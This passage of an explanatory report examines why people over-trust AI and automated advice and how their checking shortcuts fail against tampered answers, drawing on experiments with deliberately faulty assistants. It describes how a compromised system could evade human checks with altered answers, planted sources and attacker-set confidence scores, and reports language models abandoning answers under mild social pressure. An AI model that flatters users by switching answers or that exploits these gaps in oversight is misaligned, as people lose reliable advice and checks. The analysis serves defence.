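It is reasonable for people to lose confidence when advice that might be right conflicts with their view. The experiment also had no group without advice, so part of the fall in confidence could come from answering the same question twice. The advice always conflicted with the first prediction, which may explain why Rosbach and colleagues found that experts' average confidence rose, from 3.30 to 3.64 out of 5, when they had a real AI model's predictions. Many of those predictions would have supported what the experts already thought.

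Confidence helped people resist the estimate, but its value depended on whether it was justified. Among participants whose confidence matched their accuracy, 48% of those with low confidence moved towards the estimate, compared with 14% of those with high confidence. Relying on advice when unsure is sensible if the advice is honest, but it also means that made-up advice had most effect on the people who correctly recognised that they didn't know the answer. In an earlier conference paper, *Algorithm Aversion* (2025), Soleimanof and Neufeld concluded that people reject AI advice mainly because they start out overconfident, and less because they distrust AI. A person who rejects a tampered figure may therefore not have detected anything wrong with it.

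An attacker can therefore benefit even when the person rejects the advice. Suppose the manager's company requires a second signature for repairs above £60,000. If a suggestion of £80,000 raises her figure to £55,000, the repair avoids that check, and in the record she looks like a careful employee who overruled the software. A person who doubts her own figure might ask a colleague for help, which would be a good outcome, or might accept a higher price if the supplier insists. No experiment here followed people long enough to see which they do.

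The manager had made her own estimate of £40,000 before she saw the software's £80,000. Someone who sees the £80,000 first never makes that estimate, so neither she nor an auditor has anything to compare with the £55,000. As with Tversky and Kahneman's wheel, the shift would show up only in a comparison with people who had seen a different number.

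## Why do people accept a machine's answer instead of saying they do not know?

The manager with the £80,000 repair had her own estimate before the software gave its figure. Often people have none and should honestly answer "I don't know". In experiments, showing people an AI system's answer nearly eliminates that reply, even when the answer is wrong, and makes them much more confident. This is probably mostly because they expect the machine to be right. That expectation is usually reasonable, but it also removes the doubt that would have prompted them to check, which matters most when someone has tampered with the machine.

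### Deciding whether to answer

Suspending judgement means declining to answer because one does not know enough. Psychologists treat it as a separate decision from choosing an answer. *I Choose to Opt-Out of Answering* describes confidence as building while a person works on a problem, and the person responding once it reaches a threshold.

The best threshold depends on the stakes. If a right answer gains *G*, a wrong one costs *L*, and "I don't know" gains and costs nothing, then answering is worthwhile only when

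chance of being right > *L* / (*G* + *L*)

When the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a right one, a person should answer if they are more than 50% sure. When the penalty is nine times the reward, they should be more than 90% sure. The option to decline therefore lets people hold back the answers they doubt, so they give fewer answers but get a larger share of them right, as *The effects of distraction on metacognition and metacognition on distraction* explains.

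A machine's answer could weaken this filter and stop people from saying "I don't know", either by making them more confident or by lowering their threshold for answering.

### Film questions with a bad assistant

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Everyone got the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. Some could consult a language model, Step 3.5 Flash, which the researchers chose because it almost always got these questions wrong. After the first experiment, the researchers replaced the live model with answers it had given earlier.

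| Experiment | "Don't know", without AI | "Don't know", with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: live AI | 36% | 6% | not reported | not reported |
| 1b: recorded AI answers | 44% | 3% | not reported | not reported |
| 2: no payment for accuracy | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2: payment | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3: no payment | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3: payment, with reminders | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
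| 4: AI answer shown unasked, no payment | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4: AI answer shown unasked, payment | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

The assistant filled gaps in people's knowledge, but it also displaced correct answers. In the unpaid half of Experiment 3, it raised the share of wrong answers from about 40% to 88%. About 30 points of that rise came from people who would otherwise have declined to answer, and 17 from people who would otherwise have been right. By the researchers' answer key, one or two of the 18 recorded answers were acceptable, so someone who copied them all would have scored between 6% and 11%. The unpaid groups with AI scored about the same.

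Experiment 2 also asked people to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Without payment, the average was 29.6 for people working alone and 75.9 for those with the assistant. If we read the scale as a percentage, the confidence of people working alone was close to their actual accuracy of 28%, while those with the assistant got only 10% right. The abstract's description of confidence as having "nearly doubled" fits the paid groups, at 37.7 and 73.5, but without payment it rose about two and a half times. Some of the low ratings among people working alone may come from those who declined to answer, but that can't explain much of the gap, because even if all of them had rated their confidence at zero, the average for the remaining answers would be only about 36.

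Paid participants gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one. They asked for the AI's help slightly less often (4.9 times out of six instead of 5.4 in Experiment 2) and were right more often when they had it. In Experiment 3, where the researchers repeated the payment rule before every question, paid participants also said "I don't know" more often. Among those without AI, payment removed almost only wrong answers, as saying "I don't know" should.

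The researchers had predicted that payment would do less to restore "I don't know" answers when AI was available, but they found no significant evidence of this in any of the three experiments that tested it. In Experiment 3, payment raised the rate of these answers by nine percentage points without AI and six with it. Payment still left most of the assistant's effect in place. On the reported averages, paid participants would have lost 36 to 39 cents over the six questions with AI and 3 to 7 cents without it, while answering "I don't know" to all six would have cost them nothing.

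In Experiment 4, people saw the AI's answer beside every question, whether or not they wanted it. "I don't know" responses fell about as much as before, so the effect doesn't depend on people choosing to ask. Similarly, an AI summary at the top of a search page can give people an answer before they notice that they don't know it.

### Did people lower their standards?

Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people decide that they know enough. But the threshold may have stayed the same while people's confidence rose above it. If a right answer gains as much as a wrong one loses, the threshold is 50%, so people who are 76% confident should answer. A test would compare how often equally confident people decline to answer with and without AI. Experiment 2 collected the right kind of data for this, but the published analysis compares only averages.

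The researchers also argue that people who stopped saying "I don't know" weren't delegating sensibly, because the advice was usually wrong, but participants didn't know that. They never saw the model's name, and most people have found that chatbots answer simple factual questions well. When the researchers put the same questions to newer models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the models often answered correctly, though all of them failed on the hardest question, about the car a character drives. The experiment shows how much harm a bad assistant can do to people who have no warning, but it doesn't show that they were foolish to listen. The wrong answers that replaced right ones are harder to excuse, since some participants presumably remembered the film and went with the assistant's answer anyway.

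Low effort may also explain part of the difference. Blank responses and random typing counted as suspended judgement, so some of the "don't knows" without AI may have come from people who couldn't be bothered to answer, and with AI such people could easily copy an answer. People may also have thought the researchers wanted them to use the tool supplied. Neither explanation fits well with the paid groups, who had a reason to be careful and still rarely declined to answer.

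### Puzzles with a secretly faulty assistant

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested reasoning rather than memory in three experiments with 1,372 people. They used seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but the tempting answer is ten. Participants could consult an assistant based on GPT-4o, which had hidden instructions to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting one to others, chosen at random, with a short explanation either way.

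In the first experiment, people working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with access to the assistant got 71.0% right when it was accurate and 31.5% when it was faulty. They consulted it on only about half the puzzles, so its effect on the people who used it was probably about twice as large as these differences. When they did consult it, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

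The 80% overstates the faulty assistant's influence, and the fall in accuracy is a better measure of the damage. The assistant gave the answer that many people would have reached unaided, and more than half of the answers from people working alone were wrong. Someone who thought of ten cents, asked the assistant and heard ten cents back counts as having followed faulty advice, though the advice changed nothing except perhaps their confidence.

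Access to the assistant raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, and people who happened to get more wrong advice were not significantly less confident. Average accuracy across the two kinds of advice was about 51%, five points higher than when people worked alone, so confidence rose more than twice as much as accuracy. In the third experiment, which asked about confidence in each answer separately, people were about as confident when the assistant was wrong as when it was right. *Beyond the Steeper Curve (2026)* describes an experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgement followed the confidence an AI system expressed, and stayed higher after the AI was gone. If that result holds generally, a wrong answer could also make people less likely to doubt themselves on later questions.

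Using a machine's answers sometimes raises accuracy along with confidence. In *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* (Ren, 2026), students used ordinary ChatGPT, which was right about two-thirds of the time. Their final confidence was 7.7 points higher and their accuracy 6.6 points higher than those of students working alone. These results need caution, however, because the published figures are inconsistent. The reported rates at which students matched ChatGPT's answers and accepted its mistakes imply that at most about 51% of their answers were right, but the paper reports 72%.

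### Time pressure, money and feedback

In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle made people less accurate, but there is little sign that it made them more deferential to AI. Accuracy fell by 14 points on a puzzle they did without AI and by 13 on those where they could use it. Frequent users with an accurate assistant still got 71% right under time pressure, compared with 33% for people working alone. People under time pressure did not consult the assistant more often, and they followed its wrong answers about as often as people with no time limit (72% and 75%). In Rastogi and colleagues' first experiment, however, people with more time rejected more of an AI's wrong predictions.

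In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They were better than the control group at telling good advice from faulty advice. They rejected 42% of the faulty advice they asked for, compared with 20% in the control group, and followed good advice slightly more often.

| Share of puzzles answered correctly | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
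|---|---|---|
| Without AI (one puzzle per person) | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Accurate AI | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Faulty AI | 30.7% | 45.5% |

Payment and feedback raised accuracy in all three rows, but they did not reduce the loss of accuracy from having a faulty assistant. Without them, people scored about 12 points lower with a faulty assistant than alone; with them, people scored about 19 points lower. The gap between those figures could be chance, because each person did only one puzzle without AI. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. Marcoccia and colleagues' participants were paid but got no such feedback, and they still went along with most of the wrong answers, which suggests that feedback accounts for some of the improvement here.

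### Cognitive surrender and a "third system"

Shaw and Nave call the behaviour cognitive surrender, meaning that a person adopts an AI's answer as their own with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over a defined part of a task and keeps control of the rest. Someone using a calculator, for example, still has to work out which sum the problem requires and whether the result looks plausible, whereas someone who pastes the whole problem into a chatbot and copies out the reply hands over those judgements too. A person can use the same chatbot for offloading or surrender, so the difference depends on how they use it.

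*Faster Completion, Less Learning (2026)* uses this distinction to explain why generative AI appears to reduce what students retain, even though calculators and search engines did not. The interpretation is reasonable, but the paper infers surrender from a pattern of learning losses.

Shaw and Nave also inferred how much scrutiny people gave an answer rather than measuring it. When people consulted a faulty assistant, they gave its answer 73% of the time, which the researchers counted as surrender. In another 20% of cases, people rejected the advice and got the puzzle right, which the researchers counted as offloading. In the other 7%, they rejected the advice but still got the puzzle wrong. By this method, someone who thinks hard and is persuaded by a bad explanation counts as having surrendered. A perfectly rational person who expected the assistant to be right 95% of the time would also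 do well with the accurate version and badly with the faulty one.

Psychologists often divide thinking into fast intuition (System 1) and slow deliberation (System 2). The wider theory adds System 3, which is reasoning done by machines. In Wharton Executive Education's (2026) summary of the theory, System 3 influences today's decisions as much as the other two do. The experiments are too narrow to support that claim. They show that people who had a chatbot available while solving seven puzzles used it about half the time and usually believed it.

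This may not need a new system, because automation bias already covers so much. Following a wrong answer when one could have worked out the right one is close to an ordinary commission error. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes such errors to people overlooking signs of a mistake or believing that the system's judgement is better than their own, and either would produce Shaw and Nave's results. Shaw and Nave reply that automation bias refers to specific errors, whereas surrender is a broader dependence in which people stop deliberating altogether. To test that, researchers would need to observe the deliberation, for instance by asking people for an answer before showing them the advice and recording what they did next. They would also need a group who received the same answers from a person or a book, to tell whether the effect is specific to AI.

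*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* offers a more modest idea, metacognitive offloading. A doctor who lets software rank possible diagnoses has offloaded some of her reasoning. If she also stops asking whether the ranking is well supported and applies to this patient, she has offloaded the judgement of whether that reasoning is good enough. This describes well how people stop saying "I don't know", without requiring a third system. Shaw and Nave's most useful point may be that people come to treat the machine's answer as their own. People who feel that they already know something have no reason to look it up.

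### What happens to the doubt

People tend to spend more time studying material they think they don't know than material they think they know, which *High Impostors Are More Hesitant to Ask for Help* describes as a common finding in research on learning. Recognizing uncertainty at work can similarly lead people to seek more information. A recruiter who can't separate two candidates might interview both, and a developer who isn't sure about an encryption setting might ask a colleague. A tampered answer can lead them to skip these steps, which might have exposed the tampering.

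Neither Marcoccia and colleagues nor Shaw and Nave studied an attack. Their assistants gave wrong answers to trivia and puzzles, and people could lose only a little money. An attacker could choose questions that people can't answer themselves and would otherwise have asked someone about. The attacker could also have the assistant argue for its answers, as the one in Jones and colleagues' experiments did. People in those experiments relied heavily on the assistant from the start, and relied on it less only when they saw evidence that it was wrong. Those who learned the right answer after each conversation followed a reliable assistant 67% of the time and an unreliable one 21%. But someone who approves a fraudulent invoice may not get that kind of feedback for months.

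Knowing in general that tampering is possible won't necessarily bring the doubt back. Suppose a person expects an assistant to be right 75% of the time, and expects a tampered answer always to be wrong. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, they should still accept the assistant's answer unless they think the chance of tampering is above one in three. But if a wrong answer does nine times as much harm, they should accept only answers they think are at least 90% likely to be right, so they should decline this one even if they are certain that nobody has tampered with it.

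## What shortcuts do people take when they check automated advice?

People who doubt a machine's answer often don't test it properly. They skip the check, look at only the first few items, confirm that the answer has the right form, ask the system whether it is sure, or rely on cues such as citations and confident language. These shortcuts save time and catch many ordinary errors, so they are often reasonable. But they work much less well against tampering, because a tampered answer can look right in everything the shortcut checks.

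### When a check pays

A check is worth its cost, *c*, only when *p* × *d* × *L* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the chance of an error, *d* is the chance of catching it, and *L* is the loss it would cause. Suppose an assistant drafts payments for a clerk, and a mistake would cost $1,000. If 2% of drafts are wrong and looking at the original invoice would catch half the mistakes, the check is worth 0.02 × 0.5 × $1,000 = $10. The clerk should do it if it takes $5 of her time. But after a long run of good drafts, she may believe that only 0.2% are wrong. The check then seems worth only $1, so she skips it.

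The same arithmetic explains why people choose a weak check over a strong one. If the clerk believes that 0.5% of drafts are wrong, looking up the invoice is worth $2.50, which is less than it costs. A quick glance that catches 20% of mistakes is worth $1, so she will choose the glance if it costs 50 cents.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, found that the effort of checking and the reward for a right answer both affect how often people accept wrong advice. In five experiments, 731 people had to work out which of four exits a maze led to, with suggestions from a simulated AI system that was usually 80% accurate. Those who saw only the suggestion accepted more wrong ones in a maze 25 squares wide than in one 10 squares wide. In another experiment, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a right answer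 earned 50 cents instead of one cent.

The maze players did the checking themselves and bore the loss if they made a mistake. The clerk spends her own time on the check, but her employer usually bears the loss, so she may check too little even if she estimates *p* correctly. She may also misjudge *d*, because she learns what a check can catch from the errors it has caught, and nearly all of those were accidental.

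### Skipping the check

Some of the best evidence that software leads people to skip checks comes from *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera, 2019). The researchers gave 120 senior medical students lists of medicines to prescribe to fictional patients. Each list included one medicine that was dangerous for that patient. The students could look up any medicine in a standard drug reference. In some scenarios they had no software aid, in others an aid warned them about the dangerous medicine, and in the rest the aid missed it and raised a false alarm about a harmless one. The researchers told the students that the aid could be wrong and that they should trust the reference over it.

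| | No aid | Aid warned about the drug | Aid missed the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened the page on the dangerous drug | 47.1% | 44.2% | 15.4% |
| Prescribed it anyway, overall | 47.1% | 8.3% | 77.1% |
| Prescribed it after opening the page | 35.4% | 7.5% | 45.9% |
| Prescribed it without opening the page | 57.5% | 9.0% | 82.8% |

When the aid missed the dangerous drug, students were only a third as likely to open the page that would have exposed the mistake. But this accounts for a small part of the rise in errors. The overall error rate rose from 47% without an aid to 77%. If students had opened fewer pages but otherwise performed as they did without an aid, it would have risen to about 54%. Most of the rise came from students who missed dangers they would otherwise have recognised from memory or from the page in front of them.

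That calculation assumes that students who opened the page were otherwise like those who didn't, but some probably opened it because they already suspected the drug. The false alarm may also have convinced some students that they had found the problem and could stop looking. Even among students who opened the page that contradicted a false alarm, 45.9% still obeyed the alarm.

People might skip checking automated advice because checking is difficult. In *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) reviewed 40 studies and found automation bias even among people doing a single task, typically when they were making a diagnosis and the advice was complicated to verify. Many researchers had believed it occurred only when people did several tasks at once. Lyell and Coiera suggested that mental load was responsible, although few of the studies reported whether the bias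 was statistically significant compared with a control group.

The prescribing experiment gives that explanation little support. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an earlier paper on the same experiment, reports that students made no more of these errors in complex scenarios than in simple ones. Students who missed a dangerous drug also experienced less mental load than those who caught it, perhaps because they had done less checking. The complex scenarios had more drugs and more facts about the patient, but each page was as easy to open as in the simple ones, so the added complexity may have increased the amount of checking more than the difficulty of each check.

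*Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* reports that students who used the reference spent 33.6% of their time on it when they had three drugs to prescribe and 19.5% when they had eight. The median times for the two kinds of scenario were 2 minutes 45 seconds and 5 minutes 25 seconds, so the students spent very roughly a minute on the reference in both. This suggests that people may set aside a fixed amount of time for checking, however much there is to check.

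### Sampling and checking the form

Someone with one minute to check eight drugs must either look briefly at each or skip some. Some HAT-Lab participants likewise checked only the first few things the agent did. *Check the box!*, an experiment on AI tools for shortlisting job applicants, found that how thoroughly people checked affected the quality of their decisions.

Sampling works well against errors that are common and scattered. If 10 entries in a list of 100 are wrong and their positions are random, someone who checks the first five has a 42% chance of finding at least one, which should prompt her to check the rest. If only one entry is wrong, the same check has a 5% chance of finding it if its position is random, and no chance if someone has deliberately placed it after the fifth entry. Checking five random entries instead would restore the 5% chance, but that is still poor protection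 against a single serious error.

People also save time by checking only the form of an answer. A clerk can see that an invoice has a known supplier, a plausible total and an order number without finding out whether the goods arrived. Similarly, some programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment reran the supplied example, which was unlikely to expose a fault that the supplied tests had missed. Checking the form catches many accidental errors because careless work often looks wrong. A made-up reference may lead to a dead link, and faulty code may crash. But someone who deliberately alters an answer has no reason to leave such signs.

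### Asking the system about itself

Asking an assistant "Are you sure?" takes little effort, but the reply is useful only if it tends to differ between right and wrong answers. Suppose an assistant is wrong 10% of the time and says yes 90% of the time, whether or not its answer is right. After a yes, the chance of an error is still 10%. Approval from an independent source that approves 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones would reduce that chance to about 1.2%.

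A changed answer may be no more informative. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked language models to choose the better of two responses and then put mild social pressure on them to switch. The median model switched 91.4% of the time. The experiment tested preference judgements in models that have since been replaced, so the rate for plain facts in current models could be much lower. But a user who voices doubt and gets a different answer still needs some other reason to believe the new one.

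Passing the answer to another AI system helps only if that system tests it. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave language models code to check for security flaws, along with notes from an analysis tool, some of them fabricated. False assurances that the code contained a safety check reduced the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points, while false alarms never significantly reduced accuracy. The models disputed the alarms much more often than the assurances. Adding a separate step in which a model checked each note against the code raised accuracy under false assurances by 12 points for one model, but the gain for another was smaller and could be due to chance.

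The underlying problem is that these checks aren't independent of the advice. Asking the assistant again in a new conversation, for example, won't help if it rereads a document that someone has tampered with.

People may also rely on a system's record of their own decisions, for example when an agent displays the supplier they chose and asks them to approve the order. In a separate experiment, Wu tested whether people notice when such a record is false. Fifty participants compared pairs of AI responses, picked the better one and then explained their choice. Four times for each participant, the explanation page showed the rejected response under a heading that said they had selected it. Participants missed 91% of the swaps, and 39 of the 50 noticed none. One person praised a swapped response for being "specific and accurate", although it contained factual errors.

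The 91% probably overstates how little people noticed. About 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, and nine who had detected none at the time described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. Those nine may have noticed but not thought it worth objecting. The participants also had little reason to care which response won. In earlier research that Wu cites, people caught a third to a half of the swaps when the choices were about their moral and political views. People would probably be more likely to notice the wrong supplier on a large order, but the experiment is a good reason not to treat "Is this what you chose?" as a reliable check.

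### Citations, confidence and fluent language

*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 American adults. About 75% of those who answered a question about checking said they checked AI output at least some of the time, for example by comparing it with other online sources. The answers are self-reported, and "some of the time" could mean once a month.

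The limited evidence on observed behaviour is less encouraging. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 undergraduates to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. The students hovered over or clicked on sources less than 25% of the time with every system. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. The students mostly rated their satisfaction above 4 out of 5, even with systems whose references were less accurate.

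The students may have been less careless than these rates suggest. ChatGPT gave an average of 9.5 references per answer, so if 12% is the share of references clicked, the students opened about one source per answer. They may also have known some answers already, such as why leaves change colour in autumn. The researchers didn't report whether students who opened sources judged the answers better, so the study doesn't show how much skipping the sources mattered.

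*Answer Bubbles* (2026) cites a finding that Google users are less likely to click on a link when the page has an AI summary. Earlier features that displayed snippets above the results could also reduce clicks, according to *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026). People who don't click may already have what they came for. But if they don't open a citation, they can only treat it as a sign of quality, and they can't tell whether the source supports the answer.

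Stated confidence can be a better cue, at least when the system hasn't been compromised. In the experiment Lumbroso cites from Bansal and colleagues' *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), people judged whether beer reviews were positive or negative. Working alone, they were right 82% of the time, and the AI was right 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence were right 89% of the time. Of the 90 participants who mentioned using the confidence score, about a quarter had a definite cut-off, usually above 80%.

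The researchers had first corrected the model's confidence scores, which were a poor guide to its accuracy. Without such a correction, a confidence cut-off can fail badly. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025), the AI system was 99.3% confident in a wrong diagnosis for one patient and 83.6% confident in a right one for another. Someone with a 90% cut-off would have accepted the wrong diagnosis and doubted the right one. In a compromised system, whoever altered the answer may also control the confidence score.

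Wording may influence people even when the facts are right. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026) gave questions from the US medical licensing exam to 162 people who reported medical training or experience. Participants answered each question, read an analysis by one of eight language models and could then change their answer. Their accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%. On average across the models, about 17% of answers changed from wrong to right and 2.8% from right to wrong. In 58.9% of the coded written reasons, people deferred to the AI as a reliable or expert source.

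One participant correctly judged a patient's earwax to be harmless, then changed the answer because the AI had stressed that the earwax might be hiding hearing loss. Cheng and colleagues argue that a model can mislead people this way through emphasis alone. In support of this, people who started with the right answer switched to a wrong one 5.6% of the time even when the model's answer was right, compared with 10.3% when it was wrong.

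However, some of those switches could be ordinary indecision. The study had no comparison group of people who read the same facts in different words, and participants gave their reasons after learning the correct answer. To isolate the effect of wording, the researchers used language models instead of people. In a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez considers it plausible that fluent, assured language encourages automation bias, but found no study that tested this directly.

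### Explanations

An explanation could offer more than a cue, because people can examine the reasoning. Bansal and colleagues tested this with beer reviews, book reviews and logic questions from a law-school admission test, using AI systems about as accurate as the participants. Some participants saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence, while others also saw an explanation, which was highlighted words or sentences for the reviews and a short written argument for the logic questions.

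Explanations did not significantly improve overall accuracy on any of the three tasks. For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's preferred answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, which suggests that the explanations persuaded them in both cases. For book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. The researchers suggest that most people could already spot the AI's mistakes on those reviews and had learned to rely on it less.

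The logic questions come close to testing deceptive explanations, because one of the researchers wrote a supporting argument for every option, including the wrong ones. These arguments were not an attack, but they show how easy it is to write reasonable-sounding support for a wrong answer. Among people who saw explanations in any of the tasks, 42% described using them in some way, but only about 5% described using them to test the AI's reasoning.

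Vasconcelos and colleagues, by contrast, found that when they highlighted the AI's route to its suggested exit, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions in the largest mazes, which were 50 squares wide. The route to a wrong exit always passed through a wall, so people could check the suggestion without solving the maze. Highlighting made no detectable difference in smaller mazes, where people could find the exit themselves with less effort. Written directions such as "left, up, right" didn't help at any size, presumably because following them was too much work.

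The time it takes to check an answer explains much of the difference between the two sets of results. Judging an argument about a logic question can take as long as answering the question, whereas following a highlighted line takes much less time than solving a large maze. Fok and Weld (2023) argue more generally in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves decisions only as far as it lets a person verify the answer. Most explanations instead describe how the system reached its answer, for example by listing the factors that influenced it most. Such a list may help an engineer repair the system, but it doesn't let a judge check whether a particular defendant will reoffend.

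Fok and Weld sorted 29 earlier results by whether the AI's explanation allowed verification, then checked whether people using the AI did better than both people alone and the AI alone. They did in all five cases that allowed verification. Of the 24 that did not, 21 showed no such gain. The other three did, but people in those cases also did better than either alone when they saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Fok and Weld decided themselves which explanations allowed verification, after the results were public, so the table illustrates their theory but is not a strong test of it.

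They compare a useful explanation to a certificate in computer science, a solution that is hard to find but easy to check. For example, it can take an enormous amount of work to colour a large network with three colours so that no connected points match, but anyone can check a finished colouring by looking at each connection.

Explanations of this kind should also hold up best against tampering. When the whole maze is in view, any route to the wrong exit has to cross a wall somewhere, whereas a written argument for a wrong answer may have no flaw that a reader can see. Vasconcelos and colleagues did not test resistance to tampering, because their system never disguised its mistaken routes. In one version, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people in that group accepted a wrong suggestion. But a compromised system can't be expected to mark its own mistakes in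 this way.

A certificate also depends on the material people check it against. Fok and Weld accept that a quoted passage can verify a factual answer, but only if it comes from a trusted source. A passage from one of the false sources that Choi and colleagues planted would match the answer perfectly without showing that the answer is true.

An explanation that looks like evidence but doesn't allow verification can make people less accurate. One example is a heatmap, which colours the parts of an image that most influenced an AI system. Rainey and colleagues showed X-rays to 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers, first alone, then with a heatmap, and finally with the AI's diagnosis. For patients who had an abnormality such as a fracture, average accuracy fell from 65.9% to 57.6% after the heatmap, then rose to 72.4% after the diagnosis. Students' accuracy fell by about 13 percentage points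 after the heatmap, and qualified radiographers' fell by about 4.

A heatmap shows which parts of an X-ray influenced the system's diagnosis but not whether the bone is broken there, so these results fit Fok and Weld's argument. They don't test it cleanly, because everyone saw the heatmap before the diagnosis and many people viewed the X-rays on their phones. The AI was also right on only 12 of the 21 examinations. When it was wrong, participants' accuracy fell from 62.3% without help to 57.5% after both kinds of feedback.

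Explanations can sometimes make people think harder. In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, explanations led clinicians to spend longer on a decision when they disagreed with the AI. This helps someone who already has a view of the case, but does little for someone whose first guess matches the tampered advice or who has no first guess.

### Accidents and chosen errors

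With each shortcut, people check for something that usually accompanies a correct answer. The table shows when that sign is reliable for accidental errors and why it can mislead when someone has chosen the error deliberately.

| Shortcut | When it catches accidents | Why it can fail against tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Skipping the check | Never, but it costs little if errors are rare and cheap | The rare error may be the expensive one |
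| Checking the first few items | Errors are common and scattered | One altered item can do the damage |
| Checking the form | Careless work also looks wrong | Altered content can keep its normal form |
| Asking the system again | The error was a slip that it doesn't repeat | The second answer may use the same corrupted material |
| Going by stated confidence | The system is less confident when it is wrong | The same person may control the answer and the score |
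| Going by citations or an explanation | Their quality drops when the answer is wrong | They can support a wrong answer equally well |

Suppose each draft the clerk receives has a 2% chance of containing an ordinary $1,000 mistake and a 0.1% chance of having been altered by someone in a way that would cost $50,000. Checking the form catches half the ordinary mistakes and none of the alterations, so it saves an average of $10 per draft. Calling the supplier on a number from the company's own files catches half of both, so it saves an average of $10 + 0.001 × 0.5 × $50,000 = $35. If the call costs $20 and checking the form costs $1, the call has the higher net gain, $15 compared with $9.

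The clerk is unlikely to learn this from experience. Over 2,000 drafts, each method would catch about 20 ordinary mistakes, and the call would also catch about one alteration. If she judges the methods by how many errors they find, they will look almost equally good, and checking the form takes much less effort.

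## Why do people check less as a system keeps performing well?

The clerk who reviews payment drafts will probably check fewer of them after a year without trouble than she did in her first week. She may have learned that mistakes are rare, grown tired of looking, or fallen into the habit of pressing "approve". These explanations call for different responses, but we can't distinguish them by counting her checks. A break should help if she is tired, but it won't change how common she thinks mistakes are. News of an attack should make her check more if she thought the risk was low, but it may do little to break a habit.

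Checking less after a long good record is often reasonable, as long as the system stays the same. The best recent evidence of habit is a study in which people approved 86% of clearly dangerous commands. But they missed most of these from the start, and only a few because they became less careful. Seeing a machine fail doesn't reliably make people more careful. Some stop using a machine that still performs better than they do, and others follow one that has just got lost.

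### Learning that failures are rare

Suppose the clerk starts with no idea how often the software is wrong and treats every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. A failure rate of *q* would produce *n* good drafts in a row with probability (1 − *q*)^*n*, so a long run of good drafts makes high rates implausible. Averaging over the rates that remain plausible gives

chance that the next draft is wrong = ∫ *q*(1 − *q*)^*n* d*q* / ∫ (1 − *q*)^*n* d*q* = 1 / (*n* + 2)

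where both integrals run from 0 to 1. The table applies this to the clerk's choice in the previous section, where a mistake costs $1,000 and looking up the invoice catches half of all mistakes.

| Drafts so far, all good | Estimated chance that the next is wrong | Value of looking up the invoice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | $250 |
| 8 | 10% | $50 |
| 98 | 1% | $5 |
| 498 | 0.2% | $1 |

If looking up an invoice takes $5 of a person's time, it stops being worthwhile after 98 good drafts, so she can stop checking without being tired or lazy.

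But she can easily overestimate what her record shows, because the formula counts only drafts she knows were right, and her check misses half the mistakes. If she knows only that *n* drafts passed the check, the estimate is about 2 / (*n* + 2), and she should keep checking for roughly twice as long. She learns even less from drafts she approved without checking, because a supplier who received too little will probably complain, but one who received too much may not.

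The formula also assumes that future drafts will be like past ones. That assumption fails if an attacker tampers with the software tonight, because the 98 good drafts were produced before the tampering. The true chance of a bad draft tomorrow could then be far above 1%.

In the previous section's example, calling the supplier cost $20 and saved an average of $25 per draft by catching altered payments alone. If the risk of tampering stays the same as good drafts accumulate, the clerk should still make that call after ten thousand of them, even though she sensibly stopped looking for ordinary mistakes long before.

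### Tiring of watching

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation leaves people with a job they do badly. Designers give the routine work to a machine and ask the operator to watch it and take over when it fails. But earlier experiments had shown that when very little happens on a display, even a highly motivated person can't pay effective attention to it for more than about half an hour. The operator also gets less practice at the work, so a more reliable machine can require more training. Bainbridge didn't think making operators keep a log would solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

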